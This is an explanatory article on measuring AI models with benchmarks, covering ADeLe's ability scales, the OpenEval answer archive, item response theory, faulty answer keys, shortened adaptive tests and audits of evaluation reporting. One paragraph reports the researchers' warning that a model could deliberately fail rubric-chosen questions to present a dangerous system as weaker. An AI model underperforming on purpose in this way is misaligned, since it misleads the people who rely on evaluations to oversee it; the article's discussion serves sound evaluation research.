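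Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web article about the *Nature* version, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting success on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. If that is the share of correct predictions, a useful baseline is always predicting success, which would be right 71% of the time for GPT-4o in the preprint's data. But the figure may instead be an AUROC, which does not measure the share of correct predictions. The preprint reports AUROCs of 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B on familiar tasks.

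Training the random forest takes about four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the trained Llama. But before the method can make a prediction for a new question, a language model has to rate the question on 18 rubrics, which may take more computation than asking the question. The method makes more sense when one set of ratings can be used for many models, or when a wrong answer would do harm.

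### Do the predictions support the 18 abilities?

A predictor can work well even if the theory behind it is wrong, so Zhou and colleagues tried leaving scales out. With six of the 19 numbers, the average AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.742, almost the same as the 0.747 with all of them. For o1, using six instead of 19 raised the AUROC from 0.710 to 0.737. There is therefore little reason to prefer 18 scales to a much shorter list for prediction. The main reason to keep the longer list is that it describes a question in terms people understand.

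They also built a predictor from atypicality, volume and guessability, leaving out abilities and knowledge. It reached 0.742 on familiar tasks. They take this as a criticism of the benchmarks, since much of a model's success on them is related to how familiar the questions are, how long they are and how easy they are to guess.

The most direct test of the abilities replaces the random forest with a formula. The formula uses the curve above, with *k* set to 1, to turn each gap between ability and demand into a probability, and then combines these probabilities into one. Zhou and colleagues introduce their approach with a system that has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

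Suppose a model with an ability of 4.3 on all 18 scales is given the medical question. For applied sciences the gap is 4.3 − 5 = −0.7, which gives a 33% chance of success. For natural sciences it is 0.3, which gives 57%. On the five scales where the question demands nothing, the chance is 99%. The version of the formula that best separated successes from failures combines the 18 probabilities with a nineteenth, the chance of guessing correctly, which is zero here. It takes the fourth root of each probability, averages the roots and raises the average to the fourth power. This gives low values somewhat more weight than a plain average would. The predicted chance of success is 68%.

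So the model probably lacks the medical knowledge that the question needs, but the formula still predicts success because the model easily meets the question's other demands. For the four abilities in the researchers' own example, the formula gives a 57% chance of success, though they had predicted failure. On familiar tasks, the formula's AUROC was 0.757, barely above the 0.742 of the predictor that ignored abilities. A different formula might do better. For now, the good predictions come from the random forest, which uses the ratings but not the ability profile, so they are much better evidence for the ratings than for the profiles.

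### Tests that demand more than their names suggest

Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to look for two faults in the tests themselves, without having a model answer the questions. A test lacks specificity if it makes demands it isn't supposed to measure, and it lacks sensitivity if it covers too narrow a range of the ability it is supposed to measure.

A set of civil service examination questions that supposedly tests logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on nearly every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression, so it doesn't measure logical reasoning specifically. The reasoning questions in the LiveBench benchmark have a similar problem. Three tests of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't distinguish between models whose abilities lie outside it.

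Microsoft gives an example of the confusion this can cause. Researchers disagree about whether language models can reason, and the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another. The second test may demand more, in which case the scores don't contradict each other.

A test can still measure one ability well when its questions also demand another. Any written logic puzzle requires some reading, but a model with a comprehension ability above 4 will have little difficulty with a level 2 text, so its errors will still mostly be about logic. The civil service questions could therefore be a fair test of logic for a strong model but not for a weak one. To check this, a researcher would have to compare the questions' demands with each model's abilities, which requires the models' answers as well as the ratings.

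Other researchers have also used the scales to choose smaller test sets. The method in *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them, leaving out atypicality and volume. Like ADeLe, it uses GPT-4o to rate the questions, so it is not an independent check on GPT-4o as a rater.

The original study also used GPT-4o to help remove questions that seemed flawed and as one of two graders of the answers, and GPT-4o was itself one of the 15 models tested. The researchers then dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because the two graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. These choices could make GPT-4o look more predictable than it is, and it was the most predictable of the 15 on familiar tasks. The effect is probably small, since Llama-3.1-405B, which was not used to filter questions or grade answers, was almost as predictable.

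### Stronger models, and agents

The questions were already too easy for o1, the most capable model in the preprint, even though the researchers had picked benchmarks on which models about as good as GPT-4 scored below 75%. On some scales, the best models got more than half of even the level 5 questions right, so their estimated abilities were above 5, beyond the range of the data. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that success is zero at level 20, which the researchers add to each curve fit as an imaginary point with half of the total weight. The problem is worse for stronger models, because more of their curves have to be guessed.

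Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and a second rubric that splits level 5 into levels from 5 to 10. Existing ratings below 5 would stay the same, so older models would keep roughly the same ability scores. The *Nature* version also seems to cover a newer model, GPT-5. Microsoft names GPT-5 and o1 as reasoning models that do better than standard ones but still perform worse as the demands increase.

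The curves offer a partial check on the 2024 finding about easy questions. If a model is reliable on easy questions, its curve should start near 100%. The smallest DeepSeek model's curve starts far lower on many scales, and GPT-4o's does so on fewer, which suggests that stronger models are more reliable on easy questions. But the researchers had excluded easy benchmarks, and no question in the set has a 0 on every scale. The start of each curve is therefore an estimate based on little data, and it can't show whether today's best models still make mistakes in basic arithmetic.

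Zhou and colleagues warn that publishing the scales also has a risk, because a dishonest company could use the rubrics to choose which questions its model should deliberately get wrong, giving a dangerous model the believable profile of a weaker one. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a co-author hopes to extend the method to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Someone faking a profile would then have to fake propensities as well, but the scales might also need a different form, because higher is better for an ability, whereas a system can be too cautious or too bold.

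The preprint has little evidence about agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. All its questions are text with a single answer that another model can check, and few involve adapting to new information along the way. *Not a Number* did deal with agents, but in tasks where a series of moves led to a single reward. Someone can rate an exam question in advance, and the rating will be the same for every model. But in a long task, an agent that deletes the wrong file at step three may face a much harder step four than an agent that doesn't, so a rating made in advance may not describe what either of them had to do.

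## OpenEval: using models' answers to test the questions

ADeLe rates a question from its wording. Researchers can also learn about a question by looking at which models got it right, as examination boards do with pupils. If strong models keep failing a question that weak ones pass, the question is probably flawed. To check this, researchers need many models' answers to the same questions, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should publish these answers. Another version of the paper, titled *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, calls for this to become the default.

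They follow the example of psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Under its professional standards, test developers should try out questions on a sample of people before using them, and revise or drop any questions that produce odd results. Benchmark builders rarely do anything similar, and a benchmark can stay in use for years after it has stopped being useful. By 2023 RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce offensive text, could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT, but researchers were still using it after 2024.

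Jiang and colleagues do not cite the 2023 *Science* article, although they ask for nearly the same thing. All the analyses in their paper use HELM's published records.

### One record per question

OpenEval, the archive that Jiang and colleagues built, has a record for each question, containing the question, the reference answer, the benchmark's name and version, and a list of responses. Each response is stored with its scores and the name of the model that gave it. Because the archive keeps the responses as well as the scores, other researchers can rescore the responses using a different rule.

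OpenEval now holds over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to about 160,000 questions. Jiang and colleagues' April 2026 draft reported 8 million responses to 225,000 questions, so the team has probably removed some questions as well as adding responses. Outsiders can also contribute. The activity log of Open Eval Commons, the non-profit that hosts the archive, lists a recent addition of 2,074 questions with answers from 25 models.

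AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, from Stanford University, is larger than OpenEval, with 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million questions. But it has only about 11 responses per question, compared with about 67 in OpenEval. The number of models that answered a question matters more than the size of the archive for judging whether the question is good.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Jiang and colleagues use two classical statistics. The first, *p*, is the models' average score on a question, as a share of the maximum score. Psychometricians call it item difficulty, which is confusing because a high *p* means an easy question.

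The other is discrimination, or *r*, the correlation between models' scores on one question and their total scores on all the others. It is high when the models that get the question right also do well on the rest of the test, near zero when success on the question is unrelated to success elsewhere, and negative when the better models do worse on the question.

Suppose five models take a test of four true-or-false questions, and somebody has entered the wrong answer to question 4 in the key.

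| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 (wrong key) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *p* | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *r* | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.91 |
| *r* with the key corrected | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

To calculate *r* for question 4, start with the totals on the other three questions, which are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, with an average of 1.8. The scores on question 4 average 0.4. For each model, multiply its distance from one average by its distance from the other. For model A this is (0 − 0.4) × (3 − 1.8) = −0.48, and the five products add up to −2.6. The squared distances add up to 1.2 for question 4 and 6.8 for the totals, so

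r = −2.6 / √(1.2 × 6.8) ≈ −0.91

The fault doesn't show in *p*, which is 0.4 for both questions 3 and 4. The wrong key also lowers *r* for the sound questions, because each is compared with a total that includes question 4. In a test of 500 questions, one wrong key would barely affect the others. Here it also makes models C and D tie on two points each, when the correct key would give C three and D one.

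### Item response theory

Both statistics depend on which models took the test. If stronger models take it, *p* rises even though the questions are the same. Item response theory (IRT) tries to separate the questions from the models. Its basic formula is the same S-shaped curve that ADeLe uses:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *k* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

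ADeLe gets a question's difficulty by rating its text. IRT software estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the recorded answers most likely. IRT can place two models on one scale even if they answered different questions, as long as enough other answers link those questions. But it needs a lot of data, and the estimates are only as good as the assumed curve.

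When *k* is the same for every question, the formula is called the Rasch model. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that anyone who treats the total score as a full summary of an AI model's ability is assuming the Rasch model, perhaps without knowing it.

Suppose one model gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong, another does the opposite, and their other answers are identical, so their totals are equal. If the total contains all the test's information about ability, then knowing which of the two questions a model got right adds nothing. This requires the odds of getting question 1 right to be a fixed multiple of the odds for question 2 at every level of ability. Curves with this property are called Rasch curves.

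All Rasch curves rise with ability, so a model that does well on one question should tend to do well on the others. Apart from sampling noise, no *r* should be negative. If an *r* is clearly negative, either the question is faulty or the test measures more than one ability, and either way the average score is a poorer summary than it seems.

### MMLU and its successor

Jiang and colleagues calculated *p* and *r* for 567 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, using the answers of 66 models from before November 2023. They did the same for 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, using 72 models from after June 2024. MMLU-Pro's creators had tried to make a harder and cleaner test by adding wrong options and having experts review the questions.

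| *p* | MMLU questions | Average *r* | MMLU-Pro questions | Average *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 and above | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The table leaves out 22 MMLU-Pro questions on which every model got the same score, because *r* can't be calculated when the scores don't vary. The average *r* across all the questions in the table is 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro.

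The 144 hardest MMLU questions look flawed. Models' success on them was almost unrelated to their success on the rest of the test, and the models averaged less than 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options at random. Wrong answer keys or tempting wrong options could cause this. Some of the older models may also have written something other than a letter, which HELM marks as wrong.

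MMLU-Pro has fewer such questions, but expert review did not remove them all. The benchmark is also getting too easy, as more than a third of its questions already had a *p* of 0.8 or higher.

These results fit the claim that MMLU-Pro is the better test, but they don't prove it, because the two tests were given to different models. Models that vary a lot in ability tend to produce higher values of *r* than similar ones, whatever the questions are like. Jiang and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of the questions' design from that of the choice of models. To do so, someone would have to give both tests to the same models.

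They checked how much the MMLU-Pro figures depend on which models were used. They added 50 more models, drew 1,000 random samples of 72 from the larger pool, and recalculated the statistics each time. The order of the questions hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.99 for *p* and 0.97 for *r*. But the 90% range for a single question's *r* was 0.23 wide on average, so a question with a measured *r* of 0.1 might have a true value of zero. The models are also not independent test takers as pupils are, since many share training data or descend from the same earlier model.

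### A deduction test that sorted itself by animal

The fifteenth task in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises, is supposed to test deduction. In one question, sheep, cats and wolves are afraid of mice, mice are afraid of wolves, and Emily is a wolf. The model has to say what Emily is afraid of, and the correct answer is mice. The other questions have the same form with different names and animals.

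If success depended only on deduction, it shouldn't matter which animal was the answer. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 of these questions by which models got them right, without using their text. The questions fell into three groups that largely matched the answers. For example, nearly all the questions with the answer "wolf" were in one group, and those with the answer "sheep" were in another.

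So whether a model got a question right depended partly on which animals it tended to name. Some models may have relied on the common-sense idea that wolves are frightening and sheep are not. A model that always answered "wolf" would get about a third of the questions right without deducing anything, and someone who saw only its average score could not tell this from weak deduction.

The grouping explains differences between models, so it doesn't rule out that some of them could deduce. A model that got everything right would have no effect on the groups. But a developer comparing two middling scores on this task would partly be comparing the models' preferences for certain animals.

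### Four abilities in MMLU-Pro

Jiang and colleagues also looked for hidden abilities behind the MMLU-Pro scores, using the score on every question. Burnell and colleagues had done a similar analysis in 2023 with HELM's task scores. Jiang and colleagues kept four factors, gave GPT-5 the 100 questions most strongly related to each, and revised the factor labels it generated.

| Label | One of the questions |
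|---|---|
| Formal, quantitative, multi-step modelling | Find the voltage that an electrical transformer needs |
| Recall of a subject and simple reasoning | Name the Federal Reserve's main instruments of control |
| Conceptual understanding and explanation | Say what "hypothesis testing" means |
| Applied synthesis and judgement of cases | Explain how a lower price might reduce demand |

Questions from one subject, such as physics or psychology, could belong to different factors. If that holds up, the breakdown by subject that most readers see is a poor guide to what is hard for models.

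To check the labels, the researchers compared models' scores on each group of questions with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. They had predicted that the quantitative factor would correlate with both tests, and that the applied factor would correlate more strongly with GPQA. The results broadly matched these predictions. Recall and conceptual understanding correlated only weakly with either test.

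Jiang and colleagues call the labels exploratory. The factors may well be real patterns in the answers, but their names are guesses. Defining "hypothesis testing" may take no more understanding than listing the Federal Reserve's instruments. The researchers say that these reasoning abilities support MMLU-Pro's aim of demanding more reasoning than MMLU, but their analysis of MMLU produced the same four labels and a fifth. In that analysis, "conceptual understanding" included a question that asks for the name of a hidden part of the internet.

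### Finding faulty questions

Truong and colleagues used HELM's records to look for faulty questions in nine benchmarks, each answered by 40 to 91 models. For every pair of questions in a benchmark, they estimated the correlation between success on one and success on the other. They then averaged the correlations for each question and sent the 50 questions with the lowest averages in each benchmark to reviewers. Two medical professionals checked the medical tests, and a native speaker checked the Thai one. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 questions reviewed were faulty.

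For comparison, an earlier review of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. At that rate, 50 questions picked at random would include four or five invalid ones. Using the new method, the reviewer found 16 invalid questions that the earlier review had missed.

Some of the faults were in the scoring. One GSM8K problem asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. HELM's software accepted $7 but marked $7.00 wrong, so it penalised models for writing prices the way the question does. In another case it treated 3 PM and 15:00 as different times. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had a fault, nearly always in the scoring.

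In AIR-Bench, a safety test, one prompt uses Australian slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that misinterpreted the slang wrote about an actual bird and scored better for avoiding a harmful stereotype. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software misread the numeral seven as a three, removing the right answer from the options.

According to Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the earlier review and the second-highest after it. This is a much bigger change than most in the HELM comparisons. When most models get nearly everything right, a few bad questions can change the models' ranking.

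The 84% is the best of nine results, and it doesn't measure how many faulty questions remained among those nobody reviewed. The method works better with more models and a wider range of developers. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which rules out many newer tests.

### When strong models reject the answer key

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked specifically for wrong keys. They gave 114 models 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, including tests in which a model has to choose the better of several responses. They used a longer version of the IRT formula:

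chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−k(θ − b)))

The floor, *c*, allows for lucky guesses. The ceiling, *d*, is the chance that an extremely strong model would match the key, and it should be close to 1 for a sound question. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once at 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, which makes the question suspect.

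Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong answer key. Ranking questions by lowest *r* alone gave 88%. Among the top 100, both methods gave 98%, so the classical statistic from the table of five models would have worked just as well for a benchmark builder who could check only a hundred questions.

These percentages probably look better than they should, because GPT-5.4, rather than human experts, decided which keys were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, they will reject a correct key, and the judges may agree with them. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged questions by hand and found real errors, but that doesn't give an independent error rate.

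Answer keys can be wrong because benchmark builders copy old questions, along with their errors, into new tests. Land and Bikel found mistakes from GSM8K in later benchmarks, sometimes in many variants. Other keys were wrong because a construction rule was applied too literally. In one, a response was marked as the better advice on business etiquette in Japan even though it claimed that women are expected to lead meetings.

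Wrong keys can also help identify models that have learned a test's answers, because such models will tend to repeat its errors. Most reward models, which score other models' answers during training, agreed with the suspect keys about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed 78% of the time. The 40 million public comparisons it trained on may have overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which happened. An ordinary leaderboard would have counted each agreement with a wrong key in the model's favour.

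### Asking fewer questions

Archives of answers can also make testing cheaper. If earlier models nearly always got two questions both right or both wrong, asking a new model the second question adds little information. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reported that 100 carefully chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on the roughly 14,000 in MMLU. For a model with a true score of 80%, an estimate from 100 random questions would have a standard error of 4 points, so choosing questions carefully is only worthwhile if it gives a smaller error.

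Later methods often choose the questions during the test. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of a commercial agent that its developers keep changing, describes one procedure. Software estimates the difficulty of every question from earlier runs and guesses the new version's ability. It then picks the question with the highest value of

information = P × (1 − P)

where P is the predicted chance of success. After each answer it updates the ability and picks again. The information is greatest, at 0.25, when the chance is 50%. At 99% it is about 0.01, so one well-matched question is worth about 25 that the agent was almost certain to pass.

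By itself, the share of right answers in such a test doesn't measure an agent's ability, because the software keeps choosing questions that the agent has about an even chance of passing. A good agent and a bad one would both get roughly half right. To estimate the agent's score on the full set of questions, the software uses the agent's estimated ability to predict the result on every question it didn't ask. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable estimates of ability from 50 questions out of 37,682.

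An evaluator can also give every model the same fixed subset of questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that a fixed subset is ready to use, but some of its questions will be a poor match for some models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these methods, points out that in adaptive tests each model answers different questions, which makes results harder to compare directly and to reproduce.

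### Where short tests go wrong

All these predictions assume that a new model will resemble earlier ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. One simple method tests the new model on a random sample of questions and uses a regression on earlier models' answers to predict its results on the rest. It beat most of the others, so choosing the questions carefully had added little.

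More seriously, every method did much worse when the new model was stronger than the models used to fit the method. Few then beat the plain average of a random sample. This matters because people run evaluations mostly to learn about new and more capable models.

Suppose, for example, that every earlier model failed the hardest 2,000 questions in a test. Their answers contain no information about which of those questions are slightly easier, or which ones the same model would tend to solve. If a new model can solve half of them, no one could have predicted that from the old data.

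Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that corrects its own predictions. In the simplest version, the regression predicts the new model's score on the whole test, and the evaluator compares the predictions with the model's actual answers on a random sample of questions. Suppose the predicted score is 70% overall. On 100 random questions, the regression predicted 71 right answers and the model gave 84. The evaluator adds the 13-point difference and reports 83%. Because the sample is random, the correction is right on average even if the regression is poor, but the result is then about as noisy as the sample's own average. Zhang and colleagues found that the gains were generally modest.

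*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeated this kind of test with newer methods. It fitted each method on models from the bottom 50% or 70% and used it to predict the scores of the top 30%. Six methods, including one that uses IRT, did worse than the average of a random sample. Only the self-correcting method did better, but by a margin within the uncertainty.

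*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* also found that new models often don't behave like earlier ones, and proposed choosing a separate set of questions for each model. That still requires earlier results, which are often incomplete. A full table for OpenEval's 444 models and 160,000 questions would have 71 million cells, of which the archive can fill at most 15%. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) addresses cases where few models have taken a test and those that have may have answered different questions.

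Even an accurate short test loses most of the detail that Burnell and colleagues wanted. One hundred questions spread over MMLU's 57 subjects come to fewer than two per subject, too few for a useful breakdown by subject. Short tests could also add too little data to the archives they depend on. If evaluators ask each new model only 50 questions, and different ones each time, few questions will have answers from the 60 to 80 models that Truong and colleagues recommend for finding faulty questions.

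## Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards: a shared format and an audit of current reporting

An archive like OpenEval can collect only the answers that evaluators have saved in a form others can read, and evaluators save their results in dozens of incompatible formats. In 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers who study AI evaluation, released two projects to address this. Every Eval Ever is a shared file format with a public database of results. Evaluation Cards is a website that displays results next to descriptions of the tests, and its developers also used it to audit what evaluators report.

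Batzner and colleagues, who created Every Eval Ever, cite the 2023 *Science* article to support the claim that people often need the result on each question to explain why scores differ. Their format can include those results but does not require them.

### What a record contains

Each record covers one run of an evaluation on one model.

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, whether they also developed the model, and whether the scores come from a run or from a paper or leaderboard |
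| Model | Its name and developer, and the online service or software that ran it |
| Settings | For example the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum length of an answer |
| Results | Each score, its possible range, its uncertainty if known, and whether higher or lower is better |
| Instance file (optional) | The prompt, the model's answer, the correct answer and the score for every question |

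Some of these entries prevent simple misreadings. A score of 0.31 is good if it measures how much toxic text a model writes, where lower is better, but poor if it is the share of coding problems the model solves.

The instance file also includes a code for each question, calculated from the prompt and the correct answer. If the same code appears in two files, the evaluators asked the same question, even if they numbered it differently.

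Only a few fields are required. A contributor who doesn't know the temperature leaves it out, so readers can see that it is unknown. Batzner and colleagues chose this because a stricter format would exclude many existing results, such as scores from old papers that don't give their settings. But a contributor can also submit little more than a bare score, so a result's inclusion in the database doesn't mean it was well reported.

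Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for three widely used evaluation harnesses, because few people would retype old logs into a new format. The three are HELM, EleutherAI's harness, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. Each converter reads the files a harness has already produced and rearranges their contents. For example, HELM stores a run's settings in one file, the prompts and answers in another, and the scores in a third, and the converter combines them.

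The EleutherAI harness saves individual answers only if the evaluator turns that option on. Otherwise the record contains only averages, and a converter can't recover the answers. The converter for this harness also enters a zero when the log contains no score for an answer, which marks the answer as wrong. The format has a separate entry for errors such as timeouts, but a reader who counts only right and wrong answers will mistake a missing score for a failure by the model.

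### How many results come with answers

By 4 May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results in 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The model count is somewhat too high because contributors spell names differently. For example, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear as two models, with 610 and 604 results.

The share of results with an instance file would be the most direct measure of whether evaluators now do what Burnell and colleagues asked. Batzner and colleagues' tables don't include this share, but they list where the results came from, which sets a rough upper limit on it. About 71% came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and scores taken from papers rarely have answers attached. Another 12% came from Hugging Face's leaderboard, through a converter that copies six benchmark scores for each model. Three other collections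 of scores, from Artificial Analysis, the University of California, Berkeley, and LLM Stats, bring the total to about 90%. So probably no more than a tenth of the results have individual answers on file, and the true share is likely lower because many of the smaller sources are leaderboards too.

Evaluators didn't necessarily keep the other answers secret. Hugging Face, for instance, used to publish files of individual answers, but the converter for its leaderboard collects only the scores. Batzner and colleagues are also working with OpenEval's team to add its records. The figure isn't comparable with the 4% in the *Science* article, which was a share of papers. But if most of what contributors can easily collect is scores from papers and leaderboards, instance-level results are still far from normal three years after the article.

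The settings are often incomplete too. More than 98% of results are missing a record of which service ran the model. If each of the 31 formats counts equally, the figure falls to 73%, because some of the smaller formats include this information much more often.

Batzner and colleagues applied item response theory to instance-level results already on file for three tests to estimate how hard each question was. The questions in Wordle Arena, a word-guessing game, were harder and more varied than those in the science test GPQA Diamond, so the researchers expect GPQA to stop distinguishing between models sooner. The GPQA file has answers from 69 models, within the 60 to 80 that Truong and colleagues recommend for finding faulty questions. The other two tests have answers from 55 and 46 models.

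### Rerunning HELM

Batzner and colleagues also tried to reproduce HELM's published results. They ran three fairly small models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 of HELM's benchmarks. Then they converted both sets of results to the shared format, matched the questions by their codes, and counted how often the old and new scores were the same. This gave 42 comparisons, one for each model on each benchmark.

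Three of the 42 could not be compared because the two sets had no questions in common. All three involved Entity-Matching, in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. Each set had 1,000 different questions but used the same identification numbers. HELM picks these questions at random from a table, using a fixed starting point so that everyone should get the same selection. An update to pandas, a table-handling library, had changed the order of the rows, so the same random picks selected different products. A researcher who matched the questions by number would have unknowingly compared answers to unrelated questions.

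The largest disagreement among the other 39 was for Pythia on a test of reasoning from facts and rules written in ordinary English. HELM had scored Pythia's answers zero, which in an average would look like a failure to reason, but HELM's published file showed that the answers were empty. Pythia had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, and HELM's settings cut off answers at the first line break. In the rerun the answers were not empty, and some earned points. The two runs had used different software to serve the model, which is probably why only one set of answers began with line breaks.

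On WikiFact, which tests factual knowledge, the old and new scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. That sounds like a fault, but it may be just chance. HELM runs this test at a temperature of 1, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the model's chance of success on a question is *p*, two runs agree when both succeed or both fail:

chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

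If a model has a 4% chance of success on every question, two runs would be expected to agree on 92% of the questions. Agreement is higher if some questions are much easier than others. With a 20% chance on every question, two runs would agree 68% of the time, while a model that always got the same fifth of the questions right and the rest wrong would have the same average score but agree every time. Batzner and colleagues consider 92% consistent with random variation, though they can't exclude a small effect from changes in the software. The published file stored one answer per question and the rerun stored five, so the two runs didn't have quite the same chance of success.

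A few smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and the team could not find their cause. The shared records revealed the empty answers, but the researchers needed HELM's own logs and code to explain them. The exercise covered only three small models, so it can't show how often published results are wrong.

### An audit of 101,955 results

In mid-2026 Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, applied a common set of checks to the public record. They began by reviewing 52 papers on good practice, from which they extracted 730 recommendations, and by interviewing 12 people who run evaluations or use them to make policy. (The paper's abstract mentions ten interviews and 101,843 results, but its list of interviewees has 12 entries and its analysis covers 101,955 results.)

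They then combined records from Every Eval Ever, descriptions of benchmarks that a language model had compiled from papers and web pages, and catalogues of models. Software merged different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and specified exactly what each score measured, so that they could count what was missing. For example, it recorded a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH as the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as listed by Artificial Analysis.

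| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Only one party has reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Organisations' scores differ by more than 5% | 51.9% | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric |

For most tests, the basic settings are just the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Most evaluators could easily supply these, but they are missing even for prominent models and tests. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, 202 lacked at least one of them. The benchmark MMLU-Pro has 26 of the 28 entries in its description filled in, but 98% of its 5,079 results lacked a basic setting.

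However, a setting that is missing from the database may still be public. A developer may state the temperature in a report's appendix, and whoever copied the score may have taken only the main table. The 96.5% figure is therefore reliable for what is missing from the database, but probably overstates what evaluators never disclosed. The same doubt applies to a comparison between developers and outside evaluators. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

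Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation. This figure mostly reflects how they collected the data. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one of the compiled descriptions, so the median benchmark is one without a description, and it would score low even if its creators had documented it well in their own paper. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a description and 11% for the others.

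For 98.2% of pairs, there is no second result to compare. Scores diverged in 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with results from more than one party. The 51.9% covers only the 181 groups in which at least two organisations had reported the same metric. These groups are the fairer basis for comparison but a very small part of the record, so the figure does not mean that half of all results are disputed. Researchers also can't assume that results nobody has repeated would diverge as often.

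Some of the differences are large. GPT-5's score on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so they may not have tested the same model. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in matching names could create false disagreements. They also apply the 5% threshold to every test regardless of its size. On a test with 30 questions, two answers that change between runs can move the score by 6.7 points.

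The lack of outside results may matter most for tests of AI agents, where only the developer had reported a result in 15.1% of cases, compared with 0.8% for safety tests.

### Missing settings and missing answers

The audit's reproducibility check tests whether someone has the settings needed to rerun an evaluation, whereas Burnell and colleagues asked for the results of the original run. Evaluators can publish the settings without the results, or the results without the settings, and the two have different uses.

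A researcher who has only the settings can rerun the test, but the new answers may differ from those behind the published score. The official settings for Pythia's reasoning test were public, and the rerun still gave different scores. The difference could be traced to empty answers only because HELM had published the answers as well as its settings.

A researcher who has only the answers can check the marking, look for faulty questions and break the results down by any feature visible in the questions. But if another model scores higher, the researcher can't tell whether it is better or its evaluators allowed it longer answers.

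Sometimes a single missing setting explains the whole difference between two scores. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^(total penalty ÷ number of units)

The penalty grows when the model gives a low probability to what comes next. Some researchers count words and others count tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model reads. For Llama-2-7B on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the same total penalty gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token or 8.79 per word. Someone who found these numbers in two papers might conclude that one team had damaged the model. Stating the unit would prevent this mistake, even without instance-level results.

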